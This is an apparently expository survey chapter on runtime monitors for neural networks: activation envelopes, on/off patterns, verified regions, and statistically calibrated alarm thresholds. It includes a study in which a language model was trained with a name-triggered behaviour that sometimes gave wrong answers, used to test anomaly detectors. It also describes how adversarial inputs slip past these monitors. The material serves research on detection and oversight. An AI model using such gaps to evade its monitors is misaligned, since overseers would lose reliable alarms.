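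3. For each class, enclose the recorded activations in an *envelope*, a region of activation space that is simple to store and check.
4. During use, compute the activation of each new input and raise an alarm if it lies outside the envelope of the class that the network predicts.

Developers usually choose a layer near the output, where inputs of the same class tend to produce similar activations.

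Most of this research concerns image classifiers, which give every image one of their known labels, even when the image shows something they were never trained on. Their confidence scores don't reliably flag such images. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) ran a classifier of handwritten digits on 10,000 pictures of clothing. The classifier gave about 4,000 of them a digit label with a probability of at least 95%.

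### What an envelope guarantees

An envelope contains every activation used to build it, so the monitor never raises an alarm on the inputs that produced them. But an activation inside the envelope may still come from an input of an unknown class (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, *Outside the Box*, 2019).

*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with two neurons and five recorded activations: (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0), (0.1, 0.5), (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). The smallest box around them runs from 0.1 to 1.0 for the first neuron and from 0.2 to 1.0 for the second. Its upper right corner contains no recorded activations, because each of the five has at least one neuron at 0.3 or below. A new input with the activation (0.9, 0.9) is unlike all five, but the monitor accepts it because it lies inside the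 box.

Empty corners are hard to avoid in larger layers. A box for 40 neurons has 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) corners, and 60,000 training images can lie near only a tiny fraction of them.

This monitor can clear abnormal cases, so it is not a sound detector of abnormality. Only its alarms are certain, and they prove only that the activation differs from every recorded one. An alarm doesn't show that the network is wrong or that the input is dangerous, because a harmless input can also be new. If the reference data include harmful behaviour that nobody noticed, the monitor treats that behaviour as normal.

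If a monitor raises an alarm when activations fall outside its envelope, enlarging the envelope causes fewer false alarms but more misses. A developer can instead enclose recorded examples of dangerous activations and raise an alarm *inside* the envelope. This monitor catches every recorded danger, and enlarging its envelope causes more false alarms but fewer misses. Enlarging the bounds used in verification has the same effect, because a larger set of possible activations is more likely to reach the dangerous region.

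### On/off patterns

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka recorded only whether each ReLU was on (above zero) or off. For each class, they stored the patterns from correctly classified training images in a *binary decision diagram*, a graph that tests one neuron after another and merges branches that lead to the same answer. Looking up a pattern takes at most one step per neuron. According to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), monitors that store such patterns use less memory than those that store full activations.

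Requiring an exact match with a recorded pattern is often too strict, so the researchers also accepted patterns within a chosen *Hamming distance*, the number of neurons in which two patterns differ. If 001 is a recorded pattern, a distance of 1 adds 101, 011 and 000.

In the example with two neurons, suppose a neuron counts as on when its activation is above 0.4. The recorded patterns are off-on and on-off. The activation (0.9, 0.9) has the pattern on-on, which was not recorded, so this monitor flags the case that the box missed. But it accepts (50, 0.2), which is far outside the box, because the pattern on-off was recorded. Widening the set of recorded patterns by a distance of 1 adds the two remaining patterns, so the monitor can then never raise an alarm.

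Widening had the following effect when tested on a digit classifier that mislabelled 1.19% of the validation images. The false-alarm rate and coverage are calculated from the published percentages, and the property to detect is a wrong label.

| Neurons allowed to differ | Images flagged | False-alarm rate | Coverage of wrong labels | Share of alarms that were wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
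| 0 | 7.66% | 6.9% | 69% | 10.70% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 1.6% | 37% | 21.89% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 0.4% | 16% | 31.66% |

Widening by two neurons makes an alarm about three times as likely to be right, but the monitor then misses 84% of the errors. The monitor would seem to have improved if judged by the last column alone.

The researchers also tested a classifier of German traffic signs. The exact-pattern monitor flagged 32.92% of the images, although the network mislabelled only about 3.27%. Allowing one, two or three neurons to differ reduced the flagged share to 15.0%, 7.08% and 4.58%. With three, 54.54% of the flagged images were mislabelled, up from 10.13% with exact matching. This monitor covered only the stop-sign class and a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons, so the results may rest on few images. The percentages would fit a set of 240 images, in which case allowing three neurons to differ would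 cut false alarms from 71 to 5 and detected errors from 8 to 6.

Cheng and colleagues argue that their monitor should be easier to certify for use in cars than a statistical one, because a pattern it reports as unseen is always unseen, while real roads will probably differ from any test set. They are right about the reports, but a report doesn't establish whether the network is wrong, which is what an engineer most wants to know.

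Decision diagrams also limit the layer to around 200 neurons in practice. Henzinger and colleagues, using an 8-gigabyte laptop, ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons. Cheng and colleagues report in their 2023 tutorial that a later team avoided the diagrams by storing all patterns in a plain array and searching it in parallel on a graphics processor. Cheng and colleagues count the resulting detectors among the best available at the time.

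### Boxes around clusters

Henzinger and colleagues recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron. These ranges define a box, which needs only two numbers per neuron, however much data goes into it, and works for any type of neuron. To reduce the empty space inside the boxes, they divided each class's activations into clusters and put a box around each cluster. The monitor accepts an activation if it lies in any box for the predicted class. When the monitor covers several layers, it accepts an input only if the activations at every layer pass this test.

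In the two-neuron example, the first three activations form one cluster and the last two form another. The two smaller boxes cover an eighth of the area of the original box, and (0.9, 0.9) lies outside both. But too many clusters make the boxes too small. If every recorded activation had its own box, each box would be a single point, and the monitor would raise an alarm on practically every new input.

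The researchers tested the boxes by training classifiers on some of a dataset's classes and then running them on all the classes. They published the detection and false-alarm rates only as bar charts, without numerical values. For a digit classifier trained on five of the ten digits, enlarging the boxes by about 9% was enough to remove all false alarms on the test set. For traffic signs, where each class had fewer than 1,000 training images, they enlarged the boxes by 10% from the start.

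They also proved that if the boxes have *converged*, meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge them, an alarm shows that the input doesn't belong to the predicted class. No finite amount of data can confirm that boxes have converged. To simulate convergence, the researchers added the test images of the known classes to the boxes. This was certain to eliminate false alarms, because they measured false alarms on the same images. Detection often barely changed.

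More complicated shapes didn't help much. *Octagons* also limit the sums and differences of each pair of neurons. In the two-neuron example, no recorded pair adds up to more than 1.3, so an octagon excludes (0.9, 0.9) without any clustering. But on the digit classifier, boxes at four layers detected more and raised fewer false alarms than octagons at one layer, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. This comparison favours boxes somewhat, because they used more layers. Balls performed poorly because a ball has the same radius in every direction, while different neurons have different ranges.

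### Boxes for good and bad behaviour

A monitor built only from correct classifications ignores what the network does when it is wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore build a second set of boxes for each class from the training inputs that the network wrongly assigns to it. The monitor gives one of three verdicts:

- **Accept**, if the activation lies only in a good box.
- **Uncertain**, if it lies in both a good box and a bad one.
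- **Reject**, if it lies in no good box.

In their worked example, a class has four good activations, (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71), and two bad ones, (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381). A single box around the good activations contains the whole bad box, so the monitor returns "uncertain" for any input in the bad box. Clustering the good activations into two pairs, each with its own box, removes the overlap, and the monitor rejects those inputs. It also rejects a new input at (0.58, 0.56), between the two pairs, which it would accept with the single box.

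Frequent "uncertain" verdicts can mean that the boxes are too coarse or that the network doesn't separate correct from incorrect cases at that layer. Using smaller clusters can partly distinguish the two causes, because it removes overlap caused by coarse boxes. But the overlap can also disappear because the boxes have shrunk until each contains a single activation, which makes the monitor useless.

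To choose the number of clusters, the researchers divide the original box into equal cells and count how many the smaller boxes touch. In the example with five activations, the smaller boxes touch 7 of 25 cells, or 28%. A low share means the original box was mostly empty.

They tested 480 monitors on a digit classifier, with 10,000 digits as normal inputs and 10,000 pictures of clothing as abnormal ones. At the last layer, the monitors raised very few false alarms but missed many of the clothing pictures. Smaller clusters greatly reduced the misses for some digits but made no difference for 3, 5, 6 and 9. The "uncertain" verdict was rare, and they could eliminate it for most digits. The network classified 99.76% of its 60,000 training images correctly, which left only about 144 errors, or 14 per digit, for building the bad boxes. A bad box can also detect only errors that resemble the recorded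 ones.

### Envelopes with a proven margin

Enlarging a box by 10% may not cover the small variations that occur in practice. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, encountered this problem on a laboratory race track, where small changes in lighting caused false alarms. He considers a false-alarm rate such as 1% unacceptable for autonomous driving.

His solution computes a margin for each training input. If each pixel of a training image may change by at most Δ, interval bounds, the simplest method for bounding hidden activations, give a lower and an upper bound for every monitored neuron. The envelope must contain this whole range, not just the recorded activation. A box uses the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound over all training images. For on/off patterns, a neuron whose bounds lie on both sides of the cut-off may be either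 on or off, so the monitor stores patterns with both values. If three neurons have bounds of 0.1 to 0.3, −0.1 to 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.5, with a cut-off of 0, the monitor stores 111 and 101.

If the bounds are valid, the monitor is guaranteed never to raise an alarm on an input that differs from some training image by at most Δ in every pixel, even if nobody has tested that input. The changes may also start at a hidden layer instead of the pixels. The guarantee then covers inputs whose activations at that layer are within Δ of a recorded set of activations.

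In a test with a network that plans a vehicle's path from camera images, the best ordinary monitor had a false-alarm rate of 0.62%. The robust version reduced this to 0.125%. For a car that processes ten images a second, that is an average of one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16. Cheng reports that detection of darkness, construction sites and ice on the track stayed "roughly the same", but gives no detection rates. Some monitors with no false alarms raised only a few warnings. He describes the evaluation as preliminary.

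The guarantee does not apply to coverage, which the margin can only lower or leave unchanged. The robust envelope contains the ordinary one, so it accepts every abnormal input that the ordinary one accepts, and possibly more. In verification, loose bounds cause false alarms, but here they enlarge the envelope, so the guarantee still holds and the monitor misses more abnormal inputs. If the bounds are vacuous, as interval bounds often are in deep networks, the monitor accepts almost everything. Starting the changes at a later hidden layer helps because the bounds then pass through fewer layers.

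The margin can guarantee that the monitor misses an attack. Attackers can often make a classifier fail with tiny changes to an image. If the monitor has a single envelope for all training data and the altered image is within Δ of a training image, the monitor will always accept it. Separate envelopes for each class may still catch the attack, because the monitor then compares the activation with those recorded for the wrongly predicted class.

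### Distances and questions to a person

A box treats an activation just outside its edge the same as one far away. *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2021) replaces this yes-or-no answer with a distance. For each neuron, the monitor measures how far the new value is from the centre of a cluster and divides by the radius of the cluster's box along that neuron's axis. The distance to the cluster is the largest of these ratios, and the monitor uses the distance to the nearest cluster of the predicted class.

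In the two-neuron example, the cluster of (0.6, 0.2) and (1.0, 0.3) is centred at (0.8, 0.25) and has radii of 0.2 and 0.05. An input at (0.8, 0.31) is at distance 1.2, and one at (0.9, 0.9) is at distance 13. Both are outside the box, but the first is much more likely to be a false alarm.

The monitor starts with a threshold of 1. Whenever it raises an alarm, a person provides the correct label. If too many alarms are false, the monitor moves the cluster centres and raises the threshold for the class concerned. If the labels identify enough examples of a new class, the system retrains a copy of the network and the monitor to recognise it.

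The researchers compared this approach with three others in a stream of images where the network initially knew about half of the classes. They measured *precision*, the share of alarms that were correct:

| Dataset | Distance monitor | Boxes | Confidence below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
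| Traffic signs | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Between 29 and 46% of the box monitor's alarms were false. On digits, its precision was 0.60, not far above the 0.48 of a monitor that raised alarms at random. The distance monitor had the highest precision on four of the five datasets, but precision doesn't count misses, so a monitor can score well by raising few alarms. On EMNIST, the distance monitor learned at most 42 of the 47 classes, while the other three monitors learned all 47.

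Learning from questions also introduces a bias. The person sees only the inputs that trigger an alarm, so the monitor gets no feedback on the inputs it misses, and its threshold can only go up. This is a reason to test it regularly on abnormal inputs with known labels. The method also requires someone who can answer in time, and the researchers note that such a person doesn't always exist, for example in some medical applications.

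### Box monitors since 2021

Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, present boxes as a compromise between two common alternatives. One summarises each class by its average activation and measures the *Mahalanobis distance* from it. This distance accounts for how much the activations vary in each direction and how the neurons vary together, so it can be used to detect activations in an empty corner of a box. It works best if the activations roughly follow a normal distribution, which they may not. The other stores the training activations and measures the distance to the nearest ones. This captures more detail but takes more memory as the data grow.

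The BBAS method extends the 2019 boxes to cover convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across an image, as well as the layer before the output. For each filter, it records the lowest value, the highest value and the share of positions where the filter is active. Recording every position separately would produce too many numbers and make the monitor sensitive to an object's position in the image.

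BBAS also uses different information for clustering than for the boxes. In networks without convolutional layers, it groups training inputs by the Hamming distance between their on/off patterns and then builds boxes from the neurons' values, combining the 2018 and 2019 approaches. The clustering method avoids elongated clusters because they would produce boxes with a lot of empty space.

BBAS can also score an activation by how many recorded limits it violates, counting against the box with the fewest violations. An activation inside a box scores 0, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The original guarantee still holds because every input used to build the boxes scores 0. But a threshold of 5 also accepts any activation that violates up to five limits, so raising the threshold again reduces false alarms and increases misses. Yahiaoui and colleagues report strong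 detection on standard image benchmarks.

Unlike most statistical detectors, a box is guaranteed to accept every recorded input. If one neuron's values follow a normal distribution and a monitor accepts everything within three standard deviations of the average, about 0.3% of those values trigger an alarm. Because a box must accept every recorded value, a single odd training image can stretch it a long way. Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest leaving out training images that the network gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, but the guarantee then no longer covers those images.

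### Anomaly detection in language models

A monitor for a language model has to recognise unusual behaviour across many kinds of text. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper on heuristic arguments, introduced a version of this task called *mechanistic anomaly detection*. The aim is to notice when a model produces its output by a different internal process from the one it uses on trusted data.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested this on Mistral 7B, a small open language model. The researchers trained copies of the model on 12 sets of questions to behave in two ways, depending on the name at the start of the prompt. The model was to answer as accurately as it could if the name came from a group that included Alice, and to follow a rule that sometimes gave the wrong answer if it came from Bob's group. The researchers gave the detector only trusted examples, which were easy questions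 with names from Alice's group. They then tested whether it could distinguish the two behaviours on hard questions with names that were not in those examples. They excluded two of the question sets because the model had not learned to behave differently enough on them.

They measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The best detector that could judge each input as it arrived used the Mahalanobis distance of the activations from the trusted average, with an average AUROC of 0.87. The researchers also tried the same distance on *attributions*, which are estimates of how much each attention head affects the model's answer. These are some of the results:

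| Questions | Activations | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| City populations | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Hemispheres | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 0.57 | 0.91 |

Accuracy on individual question sets varied widely around the average. Activations worked almost perfectly on most sets but were close to chance on the last one in the table, where attributions did much better. Combining the two didn't improve accuracy significantly overall. No method worked consistently on science questions or on judging the sentiment of a text. A developer who doesn't know what kind of abnormal behaviour to expect can't tell which of these results will apply.

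Detectors that could examine a whole batch of unlabelled new cases averaged 0.94, but they can't stop an unusual action as it happens. The test may also have favoured them, because all the abnormal cases followed the same kind of rule, and a batch would help less if every abnormal case were different.

An earlier version of the experiment used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed just by identifying the name. The detection method from that version did significantly worse with more names. When a real model misbehaves, there may not be even this much of a clue.

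A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a low false-alarm rate, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A developer could set the alarm threshold at the largest distance in the trusted data, giving an envelope with the usual guarantee of no alarms on recorded cases. But in the city-population data, activations for hard questions differed noticeably from those for easy ones even when the model answered normally. The detector could therefore rank every abnormal case above every normal one and still raise an alarm on every hard question.

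EleutherAI also used the Mahalanobis distance to detect images altered to fool a classifier. This method achieved an AUROC of about 0.8 for an ordinary classifier but did no better than chance for one trained to resist such attacks. The researchers did not test attacks aimed at the detector itself.

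## Proofs that rely on a check at run time

An envelope of recorded activations is more useful when a proof covers everything inside it. The verifier ignores the layers before a chosen hidden layer, which usually make up most of the network. It then proves that every activation in the envelope, a region S, leads to an acceptable output from the remaining layers. During use, a monitor checks whether each new activation lies in S. If it does, the output is guaranteed to be acceptable.

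If the activation lies outside S, the monitor raises an alarm. The output may still be acceptable, but the proof doesn't cover it, so the system needs a fallback, such as slowing the car down. Within its scope, the monitor raises an alarm for every unacceptable output, which an ordinary envelope doesn't guarantee.

The system could also compute each output and check it directly, but with the proof, engineers know before deployment that no activation in S will lead to an output that fails the check.

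### Choosing the region

A larger region causes fewer alarms but is harder to prove safe. Suppose the hidden layer has two neurons, a and b, the output is y = 2a − b, and an output of 2 or more is unacceptable. The recorded activations are (0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4), (0.8, 0.6) and (1.0, 0.7). During use, three harmless inputs produce the activations (0.9, 0.6), (1.05, 0.75) and (0.15, 0.05).

| Region S | Highest possible output | Proof | False alarms |
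|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest box | 1.9 | succeeds | 2 of 3 |
| Box widened by 0.1 on every side | 2.2 | fails | 0 of 3 |
| Widened box with a limit on a − b | 1.5 | succeeds | 0 of 3 |

The widened box contains the point (1.1, 0), where the output is 2.2, so the proof fails even if no real input comes near that point. In the recorded activations, a exceeds b by 0.1 to 0.3. Suppose S also requires a − b to lie between 0 and 0.4, which gives the monitor only one more limit to check. Then y, which equals a + (a − b), is at most 1.1 + 0.4 = 1.5.

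If there are ReLUs after the cut, a larger region can also make more of them unstable, which gives the verifier more cases to check.

### A network that suggests where to drive

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, applied this method to a network developed by Audi that reads camera images and computes the next point a car should drive to and the direction it should face. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends to the right, the network never suggests steering far to the left". This is hard because such networks can have millions of neurons, and because nobody knows how to write "the road bends to the right" as a condition on pixels.

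They therefore trained a second, small network to recognise a right bend from the activation at a layer near the output, and required it to be correct on every training image. This classifier and the remaining layers of the main network take the same activation as input, so the verifier can analyse them together. It looks for an activation in S for which the classifier outputs a right bend and the main network outputs far left. If there is none, the property holds for every activation in S, as long as the classifier is right about the bends.

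The researchers considered three choices of S:

- **All of activation space.** This needs no monitor, but it includes so many impossible activations that the proof will rarely succeed.
- **Bounds computed from all possible images.** This needs no monitor either, but the researchers report that starting from all possible pixel values always produced counterexamples far from anything a camera would see, such as images without texture.
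- **A region around the activations of the training images.** This excludes most nonsense, but real driving may produce activations outside it, so the car needs a monitor.

They chose the third. The images came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and lanes. Recording only the lowest and highest value of each neuron was often not enough for a useful proof, so they sometimes also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons, like the limit on a − b above.

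With this region, they proved that the network's output on a right bend is never far left, but they could not prove that it is never straight on. They suspected that the network was at fault rather than the method, but did not present a real image that showed this. They described the evaluation as preliminary and gave no alarm rates, so it is unclear how often a car would have to drive without the guarantee.

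### Errors in the learned classifier

The proof covers every activation in S for which the classifier reports a bend. If the classifier reports a bend where there is none, the proof harmlessly covers more than it needs to. If the classifier misses a real bend, the proof does not cover that image. Cheng and colleagues call the probability of such a miss γ and conclude that the safety claim holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network also behaves safely on any training images the classifier misses.

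This figure can be falsely reassuring because γ is a share of all images, not just those that show a right bend. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images show a right bend and the classifier recognises 40 of them. Then γ is 10 in 1,000, and the guarantee is 99%, although the proof leaves out a fifth of the bends. The share of bends that the classifier recognises, here 80%, is therefore more useful, and developers can estimate it from labelled test images.

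The two conditions also fail in different ways. An activation outside S triggers an alarm, whereas a missed bend triggers nothing.

### Where to cut

The classifier can only recognise what the chosen layer still represents. When Cheng and colleagues tried to detect vehicles in neighbouring lanes from layers near the output, the classifier did little better than chance. They think the network had discarded this information because it didn't affect the route. An earlier layer might still contain it, but the proof would then have to cover more of the network.

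Two examples from *Prophecy*, the tool that proves conditions on neuron activations, show the effect of the cut in a digit classifier. One condition for the digit 5 concerned the last layer, which has ten neurons. The solver proved it in 15 seconds, and 78% of the correctly classified fives in the test set met it, but almost none of the network was left to analyse after that layer. A condition for the digit 2 concerned the 32 neurons of the previous layer, and only 18% of the twos met it. After 20 minutes, the solver had ruled out six of the nine wrong labels and run out of time on the others.

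*Prophecy* also describes a way to do without the monitor. To prove that inputs with property A always lead to outputs with property B, one can find a condition σ at a middle layer and prove separately that A implies σ and that σ implies B. The first proof replaces the run-time check, though it requires a precise description of A. The second can be reused in other proofs about B.

The tool can also find conditions in larger models, but so far without proofs. For CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, it produced a condition for correct answers from activations with 263,168 entries. CLIP was correct on every training image that met this condition, but on only 67% of the test images that met it.

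### Activation patterns as specifications

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) uses activations to describe which inputs a proof should cover. Most robustness proofs cover a "ball" around a known image, meaning all images that differ from it by at most a fixed amount in every pixel. These balls rarely contain new images. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, one handwritten 1 in the test set differed from the closest training image by 0.53 in at least one pixel, but changing that training image's pixels by at most 0.2 was enough to make the network read it as an 8. A ball around the training image that included the test image would also include the misread image, so no proof of robustness could succeed.

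Images of the same digit tend to switch the same neurons on and off, even when their pixels differ a lot. The pattern for a digit is based on how often each ReLU was on in the training images of that digit. With a cut-off δ, the pattern requires a neuron to be on if it was on in at least a share δ of those images, and off if it was on in at most a share 1 − δ. It leaves all other neurons free. For example, in a toy network with six neurons, eight points of one class produced on-off-off-on-off-on and two produced on-on-off-on-off-on, so with δ = 1 the pattern for that class leaves only the second neuron free.

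Unlike most envelopes, these patterns cover all hidden layers at once. A lower δ adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer images follow it. For the digit 1, which has 1,135 test images, the effect was as follows:

| δ | Ones that follow the pattern | Other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

The verifier Marabou then searches for an image that follows the pattern but gets another label. The pattern fixes many ReLUs as on or off, which makes the search easier because Marabou doesn't need to try both cases for them.

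With δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that every possible image that follows the pattern for 1 gets the label 1. The pattern covers 84% of the 1s in the test set, whereas balls around the training images cover none. With δ = 1, the pattern covers nearly all the 1s, but the proof fails. Even among images within 0.2 of a single training image, Marabou found some that follow the pattern and get the label 0, 2, 8 or 9.

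The 84% applies only to the digit 1. Across all ten digits, 7,815 of the 10,000 test images follow the pattern for their digit at δ = 0.99, so a monitor that required this would raise an alarm on about 22% of ordinary images. For images with known adversarial examples nearby, the researchers mostly combined patterns with balls. The adversarial examples in those balls don't follow the pattern, so the monitor would reject them. On small colour photographs, this combination worked for three of seven images at the largest distance tested, and the proof excluded only one wrong label for each image.

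### Smaller patterns and larger regions

Many neurons in a pattern may be unnecessary for the proof. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, removed them one at a time. After each removal, Marabou tried to prove the property again, and if it failed or took more than five minutes, the neuron went back into the pattern. A faster method removes neurons at random in groups. For the digit 0, the results were:

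| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Test images covered | Verifier calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 751 | 71.5% | 1 |
| One neuron at a time | 480 | 98.8% | 751 |
| Random groups | 532 | 93.0% | 33 |

This nearly eliminates the alarms on ordinary images and keeps the proof. For a much larger image classifier, VGG-19, the researchers could only estimate which neurons mattered, because no verifier could handle the 8,192 neurons they considered. The estimated patterns rejected every adversarial image in their tests, but the tests used standard attacks, which are designed to change the label, not to imitate a pattern.

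Enlarging the region raises coverage but may make the check a worse test of whether the label is right. The largest region for which the proof can succeed is the set of all images that the network labels 0, and checking whether an image lies in that set would only repeat the network's answer. A stricter pattern causes more alarms, but an image that follows it may be more likely to really show a 0.

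### Rules in human concepts

A pattern of 480 neurons is hard for a person to interpret. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, instead wrote rules about concepts, such as "if the network predicts a truck, wheels are more strongly present than ears". They tested such rules on ResNet18, an image classifier, with concepts from CLIP. CLIP represents images and captions as vectors in the same space, so averaging the vectors for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" gives a direction for "metallic". They fitted a linear map, plus a constant shift, from ResNet18's activations to CLIP's. A concept's strength is the cosine of the angle between the mapped activation and the concept's direction.

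For each rule, the verifier searched a box of recorded activations for the one that violated the rule most. This took only seconds per rule because the problem is linear. The part of ResNet18 after the cut is a single linear layer, and comparing two concepts is also linear because the length of the mapped activation cancels out.

The proofs succeeded only in small regions. In boxes around all the activations that led to "truck", the rule that rectangular shapes outweigh patterned surfaces came closest to holding, while the rule that wheels outweigh coloured eyes had large violations. Smaller boxes had smaller violations, but every rule held in only three boxes, each containing a single activation. The researchers attribute many violations to unrealistic activations inside the boxes.

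Later work has moved away from proofs. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs* (2025) uses the same kind of concept comparison but analyses it statistically, to locate faults and monitor networks during use. In the position paper *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) propose training linear probes for concepts such as "red" and "octagonal", possibly at different layers, and then searching for small changes to an image that break a rule such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". For example, the network might still detect a red octagon in the changed image but no longer a stop sign. This search can find errors but cannot rule them out, and its expected benefits are still hypotheses.

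Concept labels can also be wrong. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined a neuron in ResNet-18 whose most activating images suggested two concepts, small round beards and curly dense coats. When they tested both, the neuron's activation rate was 0.98 for the coats but 0.26 for the beards. A rule about beards that relied on this neuron could pass every formal check and still be unreliable.

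### Whether the activation is right

A proof about the later layers cannot correct a mistake in the earlier ones. Suppose fog makes the driving network represent a sharp right bend as a straight road. The activation may lie well inside S, since straight roads are common in the training data, and the classifier detects no bend. The proof is still valid, but the network suggests driving straight on and the monitor raises no alarm.

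This also happens with digits. At δ = 0.99, 24 of the 10,000 test images in the 2023 study follow the pattern of a wrong digit. If it is proven that the network always outputs that digit for images that follow the pattern, then the network is certain to mislabel such an image.

This problem would remain even without cutting the network. Mangal and colleagues prove that checking a concept rule on the whole network, for any set of images, is equivalent to checking it on the later layers for the activations those images produce. But their rule defines "wheels" as a reading of the activation, so even a proof about the whole network would not establish that the image contains wheels. They state that their verification is sound only relative to this definition. In one of their examples, ResNet18 classifies a plane as a ship. CLIP identifies the plane when given the image directly, but when given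 ResNet18's mapped activation, it repeats the error and also returns "ship".

An attacker can exploit the gap by changing an image until it produces an ordinary activation with the wrong meaning. Dankworth and Schwalbe cite work in which adversarial images significantly altered the concepts represented inside a network. The proof does not rule this out unless it also covers the earlier layers and a realistic set of changes to the image.

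The objection is decisive against the claim "the car never steers left on a right bend", which is about roads. It is much weaker against "whenever the classifier reports a right bend, the network doesn't suggest far left", which is about the network and follows from the proof for every activation in S. The second claim still helps engineers trace faults. If the car steers far left on a right bend and the monitor raised no alarm, either the classifier missed the bend or the fault lies outside the network.

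## Setting alarm thresholds with statistical guarantees

Most monitors for large language models come without a proof. A probe turns an activation into a score, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A developer can still use statistics to limit how often these alarms are wrong, whatever the probe computes and however large the model is, as long as future cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

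### From scores to a threshold

A case is positive if it has the property and negative if it doesn't. Suppose that after training a probe, a developer collects m new negative cases, drawn independently from the same source as the cases the monitor will face. The simplest rule sets the threshold at the highest of the m scores. The monitor then raises no alarm on any of them, as with an envelope of recorded activations. Because the draws are independent, the developer can also give a statistical guarantee about new cases.

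Let s be the score that exactly 5% of all negative cases exceed. Nobody knows s, but the threshold can have a false-alarm rate above 5% only if it is lower than s, which requires all m cases to score below s. Each case does so with probability 0.95, so the chance of ending up with too low a threshold is 0.95^m. For 59 cases, this is 4.8%. For a general limit q, the chance is (1 − q)^m. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives

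q = 1 − 0.05^(1/m).

With 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate is at most q. The formula also applies if the developer fixes the threshold in advance and all m cases score at or below it, because a rate above q would produce that result less than 5% of the time.

| Limit on the false-alarm rate | Negative cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The limit is close to 3/m, so lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many cases. The rule still works when several cases have the same score, provided the monitor raises an alarm only for scores strictly above the threshold.

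The highest score can come from a single odd case, and a threshold that high may miss many positive cases. With more data, the developer can use a lower-ranked score. For example, the second-highest of 100 negative scores is enough for a limit of 5%, and the fifth-highest for 10%. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) credits this method to the statistician Xin Tong and colleagues, who called it the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm.

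The 95% refers to chance in which calibration cases are collected. If many developers each collected their own cases and followed the rule, at most 5% of them would get a threshold that exceeds the limit. Those developers could not tell this from their calibration data.

### Guarantees on average

*Conformal prediction* offers a weaker guarantee that needs less data. If a new negative case comes from the same source as the m calibration cases, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 scores. The chance that it scores higher than all the others is therefore at most 1/(m + 1), so 19 calibration cases are enough for a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 99 are enough for 1%.

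But this is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 19 cases, there is a 38% chance (0.95^19) that the chosen threshold has a false-alarm rate above 5%.

*Conformal risk control* extends the method to other errors that can only grow as the threshold moves in one direction. Misses are an example, since raising the threshold can never reduce them. If the monitor misses k of n positive calibration cases, the average miss rate stays within a target α as long as the developer picks the highest threshold with

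(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 positive cases and a target of 5%, this allows four misses. A limit that holds with 95% confidence allows only one. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) suggests the stricter limit when a single violation would be serious and there are enough calibration cases.

Even the weaker guarantee can improve on common practice. *ConformalGuard* (2026) studied language models that classify emails as phishing or safe, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. Thresholds from other calibration methods missed the target by about 1.2 percentage points on average, and for one model, Claude, the false-alarm rate was 3 points too high. The conformal thresholds kept the rate within the target.

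Both kinds of guarantee can fail when the data change. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applied conformal risk control to the calls that language-model agents make to software tools. After one shift in the data, an unchanged threshold exceeded its error budget, with an average violation rate of 4.8% and a worst case of 60%. Recalibrating on the new data brought the rate down to 0.06% or less. But in a separate test with unfamiliar tools, unchanged thresholds stayed within a 2% budget in all 24 combinations of model and tool set. Unlike a proof that covers every input in a set, these guarantees do not extend to inputs chosen to defeat the monitor.

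### Bounding misses

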